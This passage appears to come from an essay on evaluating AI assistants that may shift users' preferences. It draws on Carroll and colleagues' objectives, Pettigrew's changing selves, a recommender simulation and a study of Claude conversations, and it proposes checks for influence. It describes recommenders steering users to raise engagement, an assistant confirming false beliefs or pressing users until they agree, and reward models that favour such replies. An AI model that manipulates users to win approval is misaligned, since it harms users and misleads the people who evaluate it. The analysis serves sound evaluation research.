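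$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(a_t), \qquad U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(a_t)$$

These correspond closely to grading against the first request, the goal in force and the final goal.

In one of their examples, a system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to seeing the theories. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 to the theories and −100 to being left alone. Over two steps, the totals are:

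| What the system does | Scored by Bob at the start | By Bob at each moment | By Bob at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone twice | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Shows him theories twice | −100 − 100 = −200 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 100 + 100 = 200 |

Converting Bob is the best thing the system can do if we judge the outcome by the preferences he has at the end. If we instead judge each step by the preferences he has at that step, converting him is a mistake over two steps. Over three steps, it scores 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone, because the longer conversation gives the system more time to make up for the points lost by changing his mind.

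Carroll and colleagues give exactly the same numbers to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge, then becomes energised and is glad of it. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob, but no formula that uses only these numbers can treat the two differently, including one that counts only what the original Bob wanted.

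### Eight ways to choose whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the three above.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | Keeps them tied to early preferences, and can still reward influence |
| The person at each moment | Rewards making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
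| Whoever they would have become without the system | Can't credit the system for improving on that course, and can still reward influence |
| The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| The person at each moment, with the system looking only one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, and makes the system less capable |
| One version of the person that the designer selects | The designer has to know which version is right, and influence can still pay |
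| Every version, with action allowed only if none would prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Judging an assistant by what the user wanted at the start can reward it for influencing the user, because satisfying those wants may change the user. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Looking only one step ahead fails with clickbait, because people open it eagerly and only later lose trust in the recommendations.

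The last row of the table is the researchers' own proposal. It is the safest, because no version of the person can end up worse off by their own standards. But for both Bob and Diana, it allows the system only to do nothing. It could also stop H from mentioning June if the traveller was firmly set on May at the start.

These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often, because the researchers chose the numbers and real people rarely alternate between two opposite sets of values. The parallels with existing practice are more worrying. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks roughly follow the moment-by-moment objective. Training language models on people's comparisons of finished replies resembles the final objective, as does asking users for a rating when the conversation ends.

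### Earlier self, later self or both

Philosophers have discussed the same question about people's decisions in their own lives. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks which values should guide a choice when the chooser's values may change, and uses cases to show what is wrong with the simplest answers.

One option is to judge by what the user's earlier self wanted, since that self asked for help and hadn't yet been influenced by anyone. But the later self may have to live with the result. Pettigrew's Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a high-octane theme park when he is ninety, which he would love today but probably won't enjoy then. An assistant that held the traveller to May after they had learned about the fares would make a similar mistake.

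Judging a choice by the person's later values takes account of what they have learned, but the choice itself can cause them to approve of it. In an example from Pettigrew, Aneri is choosing between conservation work, which suits her present values, and joining the police. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and the job will then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her current ones. It would be odd to advise her to join for that reason alone. The later judgment may also depend on the choice in such a way that the person would regret either option. In another example, Cheragh will regret writing her novel, because writing it will raise her literary standards above what the book achieves, but she will also regret not writing it.

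Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves and take a weighted average of their values. Suppose Bob at the end gets weight $w$ and Bob at the start gets $1-w$. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 whatever the weights, and converting him wins if

$$200w - 200(1-w) > 20$$

which means that $w$ is above 0.55. Pettigrew gives more weight to selves who resemble the present one, which would protect Bob.

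The main objection is that the theory leaves open the hardest question, which is how much weight each self should get. In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), Susanne Burri points out that the rational part of the theory requires only that the weights add up to one. Pettigrew describes Fernando, who wants to bind his future, more selfish self to give part of his pension to charity. Favouring the present self supports his plan. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who is selfish now but expects to become generous. Under the same rule, she should spend the money on portraits of herself and her pets, although her later values seem better.

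An evaluator who averages a user's ratings from before and after a shift also has to assume that a 4 meant the same thing both times. Pettigrew (2017), in an earlier draft of the book, compares utility to temperature, which has no single correct scale. Dividing all of the converted Bob's scores by ten would leave his preferences unchanged. But he would then give his conversion a score of only 20, so no choice of weights would rank converting him above leaving him alone.

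### Informed endorsement

Another approach is to ask what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts and could think calmly. This works well for the travel example, where H's traveller would still choose June after seeing every fare, while G's might go back to May on learning that it wasn't sold out. It might also distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, if Bob's new enthusiasm depended on false beliefs.

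Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can put a person into this ideal state or reliably work out what they would say in it. L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a deeper difficulty. In a survey article of the same name, Villiger (2024) summarizes her main argument that a new experience can teach us something we couldn't have learned without it and can also change us personally. Paul (2019) uses the example of an invitation to become a vampire. However much a person reads beforehand, they can't know what being a vampire is like until they are one. If they approve afterwards, they do so as someone the experience has changed.

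Paul's argument matters for an assistant that helps someone decide whether to have a child or leave a religion, but much less for one that helps choose flights, where the missing facts are fares and dates. For everyday tasks, informed endorsement is the best of the four options, because an evaluator can approximate it by correcting the assistant's errors and asking the user again. Informed endorsement is less decisive when the assistant wore the user down, since the user may already have known all the facts.

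### What recommenders do to simulated preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a recommender would shift users' preferences if doing so increased engagement. They simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected to be offered. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, so a recommender could engage them more. They trained one recommender to maximise engagement over the whole session. They trained a second to do the same while also choosing items that would suit both the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations.

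| Recommender | By the preferences it produced | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

By the preferences it had produced, the engagement-only recommender did best. By the preferences users started with, its recommendations were worth nothing.

The researchers built the simulation so that steering users would benefit the recommender, so we can't use it to estimate how much real recommenders steer users. The second recommender predictably scored better on the measures it was trained to improve. The useful result for evaluators is that the same recommendations can look excellent or worthless depending on which version of the user scores them, and that evaluators who measure only engagement will miss the difference.

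In practice, a company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from users' choices. Evaluation with the inferred preferences ranked the two recommenders correctly but overrated the one that steered users. Measured by initial preferences, that recommender scored 1.28 instead of −0.08.

### How users rated conversations that may have misled them

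The largest study of real conversations comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that the user would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements to the assistant, or hand over personal decisions and actions. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" and count it as "actualized" when the transcript contains signs that the harm occurred.

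Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, the assistant confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance. In others, users sent romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

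The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs up in moderate and severe cases with the share overall.

| Type of harm | Where there was a risk | Where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Moral judgements handed over | Above average | Below average |
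| Decisions or actions handed over | Above average | Below average |

People who had apparently come to believe something false were more likely than average to approve of the conversation. This is the clearest reason here not to rely on a user's opinion at the end. Ratings in the other two rows are low partly by definition, because the signs of harm often included expressions of regret. A user who regretted a message but never returned to say so wouldn't be counted as harmed.

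This is not direct evidence that the assistant caused anyone's goals to change. Many of these users arrived looking for confirmation, and the researchers had no ratings from the same people for a more careful reply. Only some users leave ratings. The labels are also approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's label, but the scale had only four levels.

Replacing users' ratings with a reward model's predictions may not solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement. They then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to select the best of up to 32 candidate replies. The assistant took over the user's judgement about as often in the selected replies as in unselected ones.

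### Three checks for influence

An evaluator can't settle which self is right, but can collect evidence from more than one of them.

The simplest check is to record the goal before help begins. The traveller would write down Lisbon, May and cheap, with the reason for each and how firm it is. Grading replies against both this record and the current goal would flag G, which scores 12 by one standard and 8 by the other, but it would also flag H, which scores 14 and 10. The record shows that the goal changed but not what changed it. The reasons help a little, since a move to June deserves a closer look if the traveller chose May for a friend's wedding. Writing everything down may also make people more attached to a plan.

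To find out what caused the shift, the evaluator needs a comparison group. Travellers who want to fly in May could be assigned at random to an assistant, to a plain and accurate list of fares, or to no help. The effect beyond the facts on the list is

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{move to June} \mid \text{assistant}) - P(\text{move to June} \mid \text{fare list})$$

Suppose 10% of people move to June without help, 30% with the list, 30% with H and 55% with G. H's excess over the list is 0 and G's is 25 percentage points. Comparing the list with no help shows that the fares themselves moved about 20% of people. Experiments of this kind can detect subtle influence. Sharma and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that talking to a flattering assistant made people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else.

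A comparison can't identify which individuals the assistant swayed or show that its influence was bad. The assistant might persuade more people than the list does by explaining something true that the list leaves out. Even when the excess is zero, the assistant could have pushed some people towards June and an equal number away from it, so the evaluator should also count how many people in each group ended up with a different plan from the one they recorded.

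The remaining check is a follow-up survey, like the one suggested for A/B tests. The evaluator could show the traveller all the fares that were available, correct any false claims and ask whether they would still choose June. This comes closest to informed endorsement. Without the corrections, the survey would miss travellers who still believe that May was sold out. In the Claude study, most users who had acted on false beliefs continued to believe them rather than expressing regret.

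Even a well-informed answer can be misleading. Some people will have grown fond of the new plan simply because it is now theirs, and others will regret a sound decision because of bad luck, such as rain. If evaluators wait longer to ask, people have more time to discover mistakes but also to get used to them.

The table shows what the checks would probably find in four cases.

| Why the traveller moved to June | Differs from the record | More common than with the fare list | Still chosen after seeing the facts |
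|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reported a lower fare | Yes | No | Usually |
| The assistant falsely said May was sold out | Yes | Yes | Less often |
| The assistant kept pressing until they agreed | Yes | Yes | Hard to predict |
| Their employer moved their leave | Yes | No | Usually |

The checks work best when people start with a definite goal. The essay writer who discovered the right tone by reading two unsuitable drafts had no preference about tone to record beforehand, so the evaluator has no earlier answer to compare with the later one. Comparing writers who saw different drafts could still show how much the drafts shaped their taste, and the evaluator could ask the writer later whether the essay sounds like them.
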